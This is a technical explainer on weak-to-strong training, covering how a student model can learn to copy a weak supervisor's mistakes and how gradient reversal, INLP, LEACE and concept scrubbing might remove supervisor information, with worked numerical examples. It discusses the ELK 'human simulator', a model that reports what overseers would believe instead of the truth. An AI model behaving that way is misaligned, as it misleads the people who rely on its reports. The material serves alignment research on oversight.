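# Removing a weak supervisor's errors from a student model with adversaries and concept erasure

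## Background: two things a student can learn from flawed labels

In weak-to-strong training, a capable machine-learning model learns from answers supplied by a less capable person or model, called the weak supervisor. A developer starts with a pretrained model, which has already learned a great deal from general text, and fine-tunes it, meaning they train it further on a smaller set of questions for one task. This model, the student, is trained to reproduce the weak supervisor's answers, or labels, some of which are wrong.

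Interest in the arrangement comes from a worry about human feedback. Developers steer chat models largely by having people rate their behavior, which works as long as people can tell good behavior from bad. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 OpenAI paper, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues imagine a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No rater could reliably judge whether that code is safe to run. They hope the labels only have to draw out what the student already knows, since a model that can write such code probably has some internal grasp of whether the code does what the user asked.

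A student trained on flawed labels can become a truthful student, which gives the correct answer whatever the supervisor would say, or a copying student, which reproduces the supervisor's answers, errors included. One proposed remedy for copying is to penalize the student whenever its answers or internal activations reveal who the supervisor is, what the supervisor believes, or where the supervisor is likely to make mistakes. Whether this can work depends on exactly what the penalty removes, which is easier to see in a case small enough to count by hand.

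### A supervisor who is wrong one time in five

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 yes/no questions, the true answer, Y, is yes for 500 and no for the other 500. The weak label, S, is the supervisor's answer, which is wrong on 100 questions in each group. The error indicator, E, is 1 where S and Y differ and 0 elsewhere. The student's output, R, consists of its answer and the probability it assigns to that answer.

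| True answer (Y) | Supervisor's answer (S) | Error (E) | Questions | Truthful student answers | Copying student answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0 | 400 | yes | yes |
| yes | no | 1 | 100 | yes | no |
| no | no | 0 | 400 | no | no |
| no | yes | 1 | 100 | no | yes |

The truthful student answers all 1,000 questions correctly but matches only 800 of the weak labels. The copying student matches all 1,000 labels, so it answers only 800 questions correctly. Training compares the student only with the labels, so the copying student scores higher.

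In practice the measure is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the label, averaged over the questions. With natural logarithms, the loss on a question is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.22 for 0.8, and 1.61 for 0.2, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A truthful student that is completely certain has a very high loss, because it is certain that the label is wrong on 200 questions. Its lowest possible average loss is 0.50, which it gets by giving the correct answer a probability of 0.8 every time. A copying student that predicts each error can put almost all its probability on the supervisor's answer and bring the loss close to zero.

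A student can lower its loss by learning the supervisor's errors only if it can predict them on new questions. If the errors are pure slips, unrelated to anything in the question, no student can predict them, and the lowest possible loss on new questions is 0.50, which the hedging truthful student reaches. But if the supervisor misreads every question with a double negative, a capable student can learn that rule from the labels, and each part of the rule it learns lowers its loss. Real supervisors probably fall somewhere between the two. Burns and colleagues describe the errors of weak models as "instance-dependent", which puts them closer to the double-negative case, and they note that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the weak labels should end up imitating the supervisor perfectly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues,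 2025) reaches a compatible theoretical result. The expected gap in error between student and teacher depends on the misfit between them, so a student that fits its teacher exactly gains nothing over it.

### From the human simulator to weak-to-strong experiments

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described the copying student earlier under a different name. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show. A second part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal computation to answer people's questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on scenes that they can judge themselves. Then a thief swaps the diamond for a fake that looks the same on camera.

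One possible reporter, which ARC calls the direct translator, puts what the predictor has computed about the vault into human terms and answers that the diamond is gone. Another, the human simulator, predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and answers that the diamond is safe. If the people who label the scenes ever make a mistake, the human simulator has lower loss, since it "correctly copies the mistake". If they never make one, the two reporters have identical loss, and nobody can say in advance which of them training will find. Correcting the labels would therefore not rule out the human simulator. ARC mostly set label errors aside and worked on the error-free case.

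Burns and colleagues turned the worry into an experiment by putting a small model in the human's place. Their procedure has three steps. They fine-tune a small model on correct labels and collect its predictions on fresh examples, and these become the weak labels. They fine-tune a large model on the weak labels. Finally they fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done. The summary number is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

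$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy after training on truth} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the model trained on true labels scores 1. With GPT-4 as the student and a GPT-2-level supervisor, ordinary fine-tuning typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. On the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward model (a model that predicts which of two replies people prefer), students usually recovered about a tenth of the gap.

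PGR is still the standard metric. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 project at Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four existing methods by hand on a chat-preference dataset and reached a PGR of at most 0.23. Autonomous AI agents working on the same problem reached 0.97 in five days. When the team applied one of the agents' best ideas to Anthropic's production training, the improvement was within the noise, so a method's high PGR on one pair of models and one dataset is weak evidence that it will work as well on others.

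PGR also doesn't show why a student falls short. In the running example, suppose that training on the true labels would give a perfect score. One student copies 100 of the supervisor's 200 errors and gets everything else right. Another corrects all 200 but makes 100 unrelated mistakes. Both have an accuracy of 90% and a PGR of 0.5, but a method that removes supervisor information could help only the first student, because the second copies none of the supervisor's errors.

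Burns and colleagues point out that copying may be less of a problem in their experiments than it will be with human supervisors. Large language models learn from human writing, so they should become very good at predicting what people will say, but nothing in their pretraining teaches them to predict a small model's mistakes.

### What it means to reveal the supervisor

Two quantities are independent when knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other. Requiring the student's output to be independent of the supervisor's answer would rule out the truthful student, because both depend on the truth. The supervisor said yes in 400 of the 500 cases where the truthful student answers yes, but in only 100 of the 500 where the student answers no.

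Conditional independence given the truth is the more discriminating notion. Look only at the 500 questions whose true answer is yes. The truthful student answers yes to all of them, so its output gives no hint of which 100 the supervisor got wrong. The copying student's output picks out those 100 exactly. In symbols, the condition is P(R | S, Y) = P(R | Y): once the correct answer is known, the student's output says nothing more about the supervisor's. (For yes/no questions it makes no difference here whether one speaks of S or of E, because anyone who knows Y can work out either from the other.)

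Mutual information measures this dependence as the average amount, in bits, by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. The mutual information between the student's output and the supervisor's answer is 0.28 bits for the truthful student and 1 bit for the copying student. Conditioned on the true answer, these values fall to 0 and 0.72 bits.

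The same distinction arises in privacy research. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) examines how well an attacker can guess an attribute from a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model converts its inputs. It separates what the embeddings leak from what the attacker could have inferred anyway from another variable. The measure is AUROC, the probability that the attacker scores a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for blind guessing. In the running example, someone who knows only the true answers can guess the supervisor's answers with an AUROC of 0.80 overall, but only 0.5 among questions with the same true answer. An attacker who scores above 0.80 overall must therefore have used information beyond the true answers. According to the paper, an attacker who scores lower may have used such information too, so an overall AUROC below 0.80 doesn't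 show that a student hasn't copied the supervisor.

All of this applies to a student's internals as well as its answers. The representation, H, is the set of internal activations from which the student computes its output, and a probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from those activations. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) uses probes to look for the truth inside models that make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the activations and applies a threshold. Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on the correct labels and got 72% accuracy on average from the original pretrained model, and 78% after fine-tuning it on weak labels. The probes on the fine-tuned model were noticeably more accurate than the model's own answers. So a student's output can be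 less accurate than its representation would support, and an evaluation of one doesn't settle how good the other is.

Checking conditional independence requires knowing Y, which is unknown for most of the training data. The developer therefore needs a trusted set of examples whose correct answers they know independently of the weak supervisor. A useful trusted set has to include questions that the supervisor gets wrong. If it contains only easy questions that the supervisor always gets right, E is always 0, and the truthful and copying students look identical. ARC considered making harder examples by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the scene from inside knowledge. It objected that a reporter could fit those labels too, by simulating a more careful human than the ones who were fooled.

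A developer with a large trusted set could train on it alone. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a theoretical paper on choosing among weak supervisors, shows that weak labels are still worth using alongside clean ones when the supervisors together capture most of the signal and the clean labels are few relative to the task's effective dimension (roughly, the number of directions in the student's representation that the right answer depends on). Removing supervisor information is of interest mainly under these conditions.

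### The proposal and where to apply it

The tools come from work on removing other unwanted properties. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced gradient reversal, which trains a network's features to make it hard for a classifier to identify an example's domain, or data source. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) developed the method further, training features that obscure the domain but remain useful for the main task. Concept erasure edits the representation directly. *LEACE* (2023), by Belrose and colleagues, prevents every linear classifier from detecting a concept such as gender while changing the representation as little as possible.

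The proposal is to train the student on the weak labels while either penalizing it to the extent that a second model can recover the supervisor's identity, beliefs or likely mistakes from it, or erasing that information from its activations. If copying the supervisor requires a model of the supervisor, a student without one should have to rely on the truth instead. Versions of this idea were among the 197 proposals that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) received in early 2022, when it offered prizes for ideas on its ELK problem. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a family of entries that train an auxiliary model to predict human behavior from the reporter's activations, in order to recognize a human simulator. ARC noted that the auxiliary model needs a target distinct from good reporting, such as people's answers to questions they are unsure about. It also published a counterexample to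 the whole family.

The analogy with gender or domain is imperfect. Burns and colleagues observe that most debiasing research deals with known biases, whereas a weak supervisor's bias is unknown. More exactly, the training data records S for every example but doesn't record E. A developer can easily build an adversary that looks for S, but S is correct 80% of the time in the running example, so most of what the adversary finds is the truth.

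The penalty is narrowest when applied to the output. There the adversary tries to predict S from R and, where a trusted set provides it, Y. The student can encode anything about its supervisor as long as its answers do not depend on that information. A penalty on the representation, H, is much more demanding. H encodes the question, and a capable student may be able to predict the supervisor's answer from it, so preventing every probe from predicting that answer could also remove knowledge the student needs to answer well.

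The remaining option is to regress the supervisor out and work with the residual. With yes coded as 1 and no as 0, the best linear prediction of the truthful student's answer from S is 0.8 where the supervisor said yes and 0.2 where the supervisor said no. Subtracting this prediction leaves a residual of size 0.2 where the supervisor was right and 0.8 where the supervisor was wrong, positive if the true answer is yes and negative if it is no. For the copying student, the residual is always zero. A developer can do the same with H by subtracting the part of the activations that the supervisor's features predict. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) takes a similar approach in settings such as healthcare and credit, removing what a model shares with an expert's view and examining what is left. The remainder can be useful signal that the expert lacked or a spurious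 shortcut. The method also targets only shared linear structure, so if a student stored the supervisor's answer in a nonlinear form, that answer could remain intact in the residual.

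## How gradient reversal, INLP and LEACE remove information

A developer can remove a property Z from a student during or after training. Gradient reversal works during training. An adversary learns to predict Z from the student's representation, while the student learns weights that make the adversary fail. INLP and LEACE work after training, using a formula to edit the student's activations without changing its weights. For a weakly supervised student, Z could be the supervisor's answer S, the error E, or the supervisor's identity if there are several supervisors.

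### Gradient reversal

The network has an encoder and two heads. The encoder turns the question into the representation H. The task head predicts the training label from H, and the adversary head predicts Z from the same H.

```
                          +--> task head ---------------------> training label
question --> encoder --> H
                          +--> reversal layer --> adversary --> Z
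```

In a language model, the encoder would be the layers up to some chosen depth, and the task head would be everything above them.

Each head has its own loss, usually cross-entropy. Write θ_f, θ_y and θ_d for the weights of the encoder, the task head and the adversary. Training looks for a solution to

$$\min_{\theta_f,\,\theta_y}\ \max_{\theta_d}\ \Big[ L_{\text{task}}(\theta_f,\theta_y) - \lambda\, L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_f,\theta_d) \Big]$$

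The adversary's loss enters with a minus sign, so the adversary maximizes the expression by predicting Z well. The encoder minimizes it by keeping the task loss low and the adversary's loss high. At a solution, neither side can do better by changing only its own weights. With η for the learning rate, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* gives these updates:

$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \theta_f}\right)$$

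$$\theta_y \leftarrow \theta_y - \eta\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial \theta_y} \qquad\qquad \theta_d \leftarrow \theta_d - \eta\lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \theta_d}$$

The updates for the two heads are ordinary gradient descent. The reversal layer supplies the minus sign in the encoder's update, where ordinary training would have a plus. The layer passes H to the adversary unchanged on the forward pass, then multiplies the adversary's gradient by −1 on the backward pass before it reaches the encoder. A standard optimizer can then train all three parts at once. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, the earlier version, multiplies by −λ in this layer, so λ scales the gradient that reaches the encoder but not the adversary's own update.

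The coefficient λ sets the trade-off between lowering the task loss and raising the adversary's loss. Suppose that for one encoder weight the slope of the task loss is 0.3 and the slope of the adversary's loss is 0.2, so that lowering the weight would reduce both losses. Training moves the weight against the combined slope, 0.3 − 0.2λ. At λ = 1 the weight still falls, but at a third of the speed it would without an adversary. At λ = 1.5 it stops moving, and at λ = 2 it rises, which increases the task loss.

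Good values of λ don't seem to carry over between setups. Raff and Sylvester (2018), in *Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination*, used the method to make small classifiers fairer. They set λ to 100 and report that anything from 50 to 2,000 works equally well. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tried to remove race, gender and age from representations of tweets, and their training became extremely unstable when λ was above 5.

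Weak labels create a problem that fairness work doesn't have, because the student's task head already predicts the weak label S. If the adversary also predicts S and the two heads have the same form, their best achievable loss L is the same, so the encoder minimizes L − λL, or (1 − λ)L. The adversary only slows learning when λ is below 1, and when λ is above 1, training destroys the signal that the student is supposed to learn from. The adversary therefore needs either a different target, such as E, or the true answer Y as an extra input.

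Both require a trusted set, but it doesn't have to cover all the training data. In domain adaptation, the task loss uses only the source domain, which has labels, while the adversary's loss uses both domains. A developer could do the reverse with a student, computing the task loss on every weakly labeled question and the adversary's loss on only the trusted ones. After training, the developer discards the adversary, and the student needs no Z labels to answer new questions.

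### Why the adversary's loss can rise while the information stays

The objective rewards the encoder for raising the adversary's loss, which the encoder can do without removing information. For a yes/no property that is yes half the time, a blind guess has a loss of 0.69. If the adversary has learned that a positive first coordinate of H means yes, and it gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, its loss is 0.11. If the encoder then flips the sign of that coordinate, the adversary gives the right answer a probability of 0.1, and its loss rises to 2.30. H still contains the same information, and any probe that reads the coordinate with the opposite sign recovers it. After some more steps the adversary will learn the new sign, and the encoder can flip it back. An adversary loss well above 0.69 is therefore a sign that the information is still there.

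Raff and Sylvester describe a similar failure in a simpler design that has no reversal layer and directly penalizes the network for predicting Z correctly. The network could then compute Z accurately and invert the answer just before the output, so H would still hold Z in a form that the task head could use. Gradient reversal prevents this particular failure because the adversary head is always trained to predict Z correctly, and only the encoder receives the reversed gradient.

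A loss that settles at 0.69 is a better sign, but it shows only that one adversary with one set of weights has failed to recover the information. The encoder may have changed how it represents the information faster than the adversary could adapt, or the adversary may be too simple. The theoretical guarantee in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* requires the adversary to be able to represent every function that the task head can. This requirement is easy to meet when the task head is a single linear layer. But when the developer attaches the adversary halfway through a language model, the task head is the whole upper half of the model, and a small adversary can represent far fewer functions.

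For this reason, Elazar and Goldberg freeze the encoder after training and train a new probe, which they call an attacker, on its representations. In one run, the attacker predicted a balanced yes/no property with 56.0% accuracy, although the adversary, which had the same architecture, had ended at 49.0%.

### INLP: project out one probe after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, dropped the contest between encoder and adversary. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), starts from a fixed set of representations and repeats two steps:

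1. Train a linear probe to predict Z from the representations.
2. Remove from every representation the part that the probe uses.

For a yes/no property the probe has one weight vector, w, and the second step multiplies each representation x by

$$P_w = I - \frac{w\,w^{\top}}{w^{\top}w}$$

where I is the identity matrix. The product P_w x is x without its component along w, so the probe's weighted sum is zero for every input. The set of vectors for which that sum is zero is the probe's nullspace, hence the name. For a property with several values the probe is a matrix W with one row per value, and the projection is I − W⁺W, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse (a substitute for the inverse that exists for any matrix).

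One round is usually not enough, because other directions also carry some of the information. INLP trains the next probe on the projected data and repeats this until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common value of Z. The final eraser is the product of all the projections, P = P_m … P₂P₁. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the probes' directions are at right angles to one another, so the product is also a projection. It removes the directions the probes use and leaves the rest of the representation unchanged.

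Developers often fix the number of rounds in advance. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds to remove gender from word embeddings and 300 to remove it from the representations of BERT, an early language model from Google. For a yes/no property, each round removes one dimension, so a representation that varied in r dimensions still varies in at least r − n after n rounds. For a property with k values, each round can remove up to k dimensions. When Belrose and colleagues used INLP on BERT to remove 18 part-of-speech tags, 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions, and a linear probe could still predict the tags more accurately than guessing the most common tag every time.

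The drawback arises because the best direction for reading a property is often not the best one to remove when erasing that property. Belrose and colleagues give an example with four data points that can be checked by hand. The first coordinate is unrelated to Z, and the second is the first plus Z.

| Z | Original point | After one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| +1 | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
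| −1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) |

The best linear probe subtracts the first coordinate from the second, which gives Z exactly, so w is (−1, 1). Projecting w out leaves all four points on a diagonal line. But the average point is now (0.5, 0.5) for Z = +1 and (−0.5, −0.5) for Z = −1, so a probe with a threshold between 0.5 and 1.5 on either coordinate can still classify three of the four points correctly. If INLP removes the diagonal as well, every point lands on the origin, which erases the first coordinate along with Z even though the two are unrelated.

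To use INLP in a classifier, Ravfogel and colleagues train the network normally, freeze the encoder, apply the eraser to the input of the last layer, and retrain only that layer on correct task labels. A developer who did the same with a student would retrain on weak labels. If the erased property were S itself, the retrained layer could not predict S better than a constant guess, because the eraser is constructed to prevent any linear layer from doing so.

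They also noticed that a property can be hidden in a dataset as a whole and remain readable inside a subgroup. Gender might be unreadable across all biographies but readable among nurses. Their refinement trains each round's probe on examples from one randomly chosen profession. The counterpart for a student is a probe that looks for S only among questions with the same true answer, which requires a trusted set. (The next section takes up this kind of conditioning, including a task-conditional form of LEACE.)

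### When no linear probe can succeed

INLP finds out that it has finished by training another probe. Belrose and colleagues found a condition that a developer can check directly. They prove that the following are equivalent:

- H linearly guards Z, meaning that no linear probe achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss.
- The average representation is the same for every value of Z.
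- Every coordinate of H has zero covariance with Z, or in symbols Σ_HZ = 0.

Cross-entropy and squared error are both convex, which means the loss on an average prediction never exceeds the average of the losses. A linear probe's average loss on the examples with Z = yes is therefore at least as high as its loss at their average point, and the same holds for Z = no. If the two groups have the same average point, the probe can do no better than the constant prediction it makes at that point. If the averages differ, the probe can beat the best constant prediction. At that constant prediction, the cross-entropy loss has a nonzero slope with respect to the probe's weight along the difference between the averages, so a small enough change to that weight in the right direction lowers the loss.

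The step from averages to covariances is a line of algebra. If Z_j is 1 when Z takes its j-th value and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{Cov}(H_i, Z_j) = P(Z=j)\,\big(E[H_i \mid Z=j] - E[H_i]\big)$$

which is zero exactly when the average for that value equals the overall average.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposed removing a single direction, the difference between the two class averages. On gender in word embeddings, this gave linear guarding comparable to what INLP reached in 35 rounds. The theorem explains this result, because it implies that removing that one direction is always enough to linearly guard a yes/no property.

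In the running example, erasing S would rule out a perfect linear readout of the truth. The truth averages 0.8 when the supervisor gives one answer and 0.2 when it gives the other, but when S is linearly guarded, every linear readout of H must have the same average for both answers.

### LEACE: the smallest edit that satisfies the theorem

Many edits make the covariance zero. Replacing every representation with the same vector would do it. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the affine edit, a matrix multiplication plus a constant, that does so while moving the representations as little as possible in mean squared distance. For a representation x, its formula is

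$$r(x) = x - \Sigma^{1/2}\, P\, \Sigma^{+1/2}\,(x - \mu)$$

- μ is the average representation, so x − μ is the centered point.
- Σ is the covariance matrix of H, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together.
- Σ^(+1/2) is the pseudoinverse of the square root of Σ. Multiplying by it "whitens" the data: every direction then has variance 1, and no two coordinates correlate.
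- P is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the whitened data covaries with Z, namely the span of the columns of Σ^(+1/2) Σ_HZ.
- Σ^(1/2) is the square root of Σ, and it undoes the whitening.

The formula centers and whitens the point, keeps only the part that covaries with Z, converts that part back to the original scale, and subtracts it.

Take a representation with two coordinates whose covariance matrix is the identity, so that the whitening steps do nothing. Let Z be the supervisor's answer, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let its covariance with the two coordinates be (0.15, 0.20). Since the supervisor says yes half the time, this means that the average point is (0.3, 0.4) above the mean when the answer is yes and the same distance below it when the answer is no. The vector (0.15, 0.20) has length 0.25, so the unit vector in its direction is (0.6, 0.8), and

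$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

P maps the centered point (1, 2) to (0.36 + 0.96, 0.48 + 1.28) = (1.32, 1.76). Subtracting this from (1, 2) leaves (−0.32, 0.24). The component of the result along (0.6, 0.8), the direction that covaried with Z, is 0.6 × (−0.32) + 0.8 × 0.24 = 0.

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the data have zero mean and identity covariance, LEACE projects out the difference between the two class averages. People who steer language models by editing their activations already use this projection to suppress a behavior.

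Real activations have correlated coordinates, and there LEACE departs from both INLP and simple projection. When Z is a yes/no property, Σ_HZ is a single vector, c, and the formula becomes

$$r(x) = x - c\;\frac{c^{\top}\Sigma^{+}(x-\mu)}{c^{\top}\Sigma^{+}c}$$

The fraction measures how much of Z the point shows, and the vector c is the direction of the correction. In the four-point dataset, c is (0, 1) because only the second coordinate covaries with Z, and the fraction equals the second coordinate minus the first. INLP's first probe measures the same difference, but INLP then removes the direction the probe measured along, whereas LEACE corrects the point along c. LEACE therefore changes (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₁), which removes Z and leaves the first coordinate unchanged.

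On this dataset, LEACE moves points by an average squared distance of 1. Belrose and colleagues compare it with the best orthogonal projection, which sets the second coordinate to zero and has an average of 2. Two rounds of INLP send every point to the origin, which gives an average of 3. LEACE removes at most k − 1 dimensions for a property with k values. For the 18 part-of-speech tags, it removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360.

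LEACE needs Z labels only for the sample on which the developer estimates μ, Σ and Σ_HZ, and the formula then applies to any input. This is convenient for a student when Z is E, because the developer knows E only on the trusted set. But the estimates have to be accurate. A language model's representation has thousands of dimensions, and with fewer trusted examples than dimensions, LEACE could erase E perfectly from the trusted set but imperfectly from other inputs.

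The guarantee also covers only linear probes. *Shielded Representations* (2023) extends INLP's idea to neural-network probes by using their gradients to choose what to project out, without reducing the number of dimensions. No known method protects against every probe. Belrose and colleagues note that erasers built for one kind of nonlinear probe don't generalize well to others. They conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data was generated, no tractable edit can block all nonlinear probes and leave the rest of the representation usable.

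### Oracle LEACE: erasure by residuals

If the developer knows Z for every input, an even smaller edit is available. Oracle LEACE is

$$r(x, z) = x - \Sigma_{HZ}\,\Sigma_{ZZ}^{+}\,(z - E[Z])$$

where z is the value of Z for this input and Σ_ZZ is the covariance matrix of Z. The subtracted term is the prediction that an ordinary least-squares regression of the representation on Z would make, measured from the average. What is left is the regression residual plus the overall mean. This is the residual method from the end of the previous section, with S as the only supervisor feature.

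In the two-coordinate example, the variance of Z is 0.25, so the regression coefficients are (0.15, 0.20) / 0.25 = (0.6, 0.8). The centered point (1, 2) becomes (0.7, 1.6) if the supervisor's label is yes and (1.3, 2.4) if it is no. Oracle LEACE moves the point by 0.5, while plain LEACE, which must estimate Z from the point itself, moves it by 2.2.

This requirement is easy to meet during training when Z is S, because every example has a weak label. It is harder to meet after training, because the student would need the supervisor's answer to each new question before giving its own. That is feasible if the supervisor is a small model, but it defeats much of the purpose if the supervisor is a person.

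Oracle LEACE has a worse problem for this use. EleutherAI, the research group that released LEACE, warns that because the edit depends on the true value of Z, it can make Z easier to extract by nonlinear means. It advises against training deep networks on representations edited this way and recommends plain LEACE. The running example shows how bad this can get. With the truthful student's answer as a one-dimensional representation, the edit leaves the residuals from the previous section, apart from a constant:

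| Supervisor's answer (S) | Was the supervisor right? | Questions | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 400 | 0.2 |
| yes | no | 100 | −0.8 |
| no | no | 100 | 0.8 |
| no | yes | 400 | −0.2 |

The residual averages zero for each of the supervisor's two answers, so S is linearly guarded, and a linear probe trained with cross-entropy would give every question a probability of 0.5. But each of the four residual values occurs with only one supervisor answer, so a lookup table with four entries recovers S perfectly, whereas the unedited answer matched S only 80% of the time. The residual also reveals E, because its size is 0.8 exactly when the supervisor was wrong. A nonlinear student could therefore copy the supervisor more easily from these residuals than from the unedited answer.

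In the same table, a probe that predicts yes whenever the residual is positive matches S on 800 of the 1,000 questions. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits how far a probe can reduce a convex loss but doesn't limit its accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues define guarding by accuracy, and by their definition these residuals don't guard S at all.

Plain LEACE avoids the leak here, but only by replacing every answer with 0.5. This removes the truth along with S, because the two can't be separated in one dimension.

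### Concept scrubbing: erasure at every layer

Erasing Z at one layer leaves the layers above free to rebuild it. A transformer's layers are nonlinear, so information that survived in a nonlinear form can become linearly readable again further up. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at the input of every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing:

1. Compute the representations at the first layer and fit LEACE to them.
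2. Apply the fitted eraser to those representations.
3. Run the erased representations through the layer to get the input to the next one, and fit LEACE there.
4. Continue to the last layer.

The procedure fits erasers sequentially because an edit at one layer changes the distribution of activations at all later ones. Erasers fitted independently on the unedited model could miss part of the concept when they all run together. The sequential procedure stores every example's activations between layers, which took up to 500 gigabytes in the reported experiments. A developer can recompute them instead, but the compute required then grows with the square of the number of layers.

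They also found that applying LEACE over many layers made the activations in some models grow until the output was no longer a number, because LEACE's projection is oblique and can stretch a vector. They fixed this by blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection, which never stretches a vector, in the proportion that keeps the total variance from growing. The blend still erases the concept, because both projections bring the covariance with the concept to zero, and so does any weighted average of them.

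INLP is unsuitable for this. According to Belrose and colleagues, the dimensions it removes at each layer add up until the model produces gibberish.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Labels needed | Probes covered | Do the student's weights change? | Place in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient reversal | Z for the adversary's training examples | No guarantee; at best, probes like the adversary | Yes | During training |
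| INLP | Z for a fitting sample | Linear probes, to the accuracy at which the rounds stop | No, except a retrained last layer | After training |
| LEACE | Z for a fitting sample | All linear probes, measured by convex loss | No | After training, or as a fixed layer below a part still in training |
| Concept scrubbing | Z for a fitting sample | The same, at the input of every layer | No | After training |
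| Oracle LEACE | Z for a fitting sample and for every later input | The same as LEACE, but nonlinear probes may gain | No | On stored representations, for analysis |

The column on weights matters more for a student than in fairness work. Gradient reversal can, at least in principle, steer the student away from learning the supervisor's errors. An eraser added after training acts on a student that has already learned them, and it leaves the weights that compute them in place. Gaintseva and colleagues note that a developer can merge an affine edit into the model's weight matrices, which saves computation at run time but doesn't change what the layers below have learned.

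Belrose and colleagues suggest applying concept scrubbing during pretraining or fine-tuning, so that the student learns under the constraint from the start. They leave open whether gradient descent would make the scrubbing ineffective by encoding the concept in a completely nonlinear way.

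## Proofs about the target: why the penalty must condition on the truth

An adversary or eraser removes whatever property the developer targets, so the choice of target determines what the student can keep. Neither the supervisor's answer, S, nor its error, E, works as a target by itself. A penalty on S also applies to a student that answers truthfully, and a penalty on E can miss a student that copies the supervisor. In theory, penalizing S only among questions with the same true answer works, but it requires someone to know the true answers.

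### Three penalties on the running example

In the running example, suppose the penalty is the mutual information between the student's output R and the target, which is roughly what a perfect adversary would measure. The table gives this penalty in bits for five students. One of them, which is new, copies the supervisor's 100 false yeses and corrects its 100 false noes.

| Student | Correct answers | Penalty on S | Penalty on E | Penalty on S given Y |
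|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 1,000 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies only the false yeses | 900 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Copying | 800 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Always answers yes | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flips a coin | about 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The truthful student incurs a penalty of 0.28 bits on S because the truth itself predicts S. To reduce the penalty to zero, a student has to make its output independent of S, which limits how many questions it can answer correctly. Suppose the student answers correctly a share a of the 800 questions that the supervisor gets right and a share b of the 200 that it gets wrong, with the same shares for true yeses and true noes. Where the supervisor says yes, the student says yes on 400a + 100(1 − b) questions. Where the supervisor says no, the student says yes on 100b + 400(1 − a). Independence requires these two counts to be equal, so 800a = 300 + 200b. The student's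 total of correct answers, 800a + 200b, is then 300 + 400b, which reaches its maximum of 700 at b = 1.

So the best student that satisfies this penalty is less accurate than its supervisor. It corrects all 200 of the supervisor's errors but gets wrong 300 of the 800 questions the supervisor answers correctly. It also needs exact information about where the supervisor errs, which the penalty was meant to remove.

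The penalty on E fails in the other direction. The copying student says yes to 500 questions and no to 500, and the supervisor is wrong on 100 in each group. The student's answer therefore gives no information about E, and its penalty is zero. The student is wrong on exactly the questions that the supervisor got wrong, but detecting this requires the true answers. The student that copies only the false yeses is penalized, because 200 of its 600 yeses, and none of its noes, fall on questions that the supervisor got wrong. It could reduce its penalty to zero by copying the other 100 errors as well.

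The conditional penalty, on S given Y, ranks these three students correctly. It is 0 bits for the student that copied no errors, 0.36 bits for the one that copied 100, and 0.72 bits for the one that copied 200.

The penalty on E fails even when the two kinds of error are not equally common. Suppose the supervisor instead gives 150 false noes and 50 false yeses, which leaves it right 80% of the time. It is wrong on 12.5% of its yeses and 25% of its noes, so the penalty on E is 0.02 bits for the copying student. It is wrong on 30% of the true yeses and 10% of the true noes, so the penalty is 0.05 bits for the truthful student and now favors copying. The penalty on S is still 0.30 bits for the truthful student. The conditional penalty is 0 for the truthful student and 0.68 bits for the copying one.

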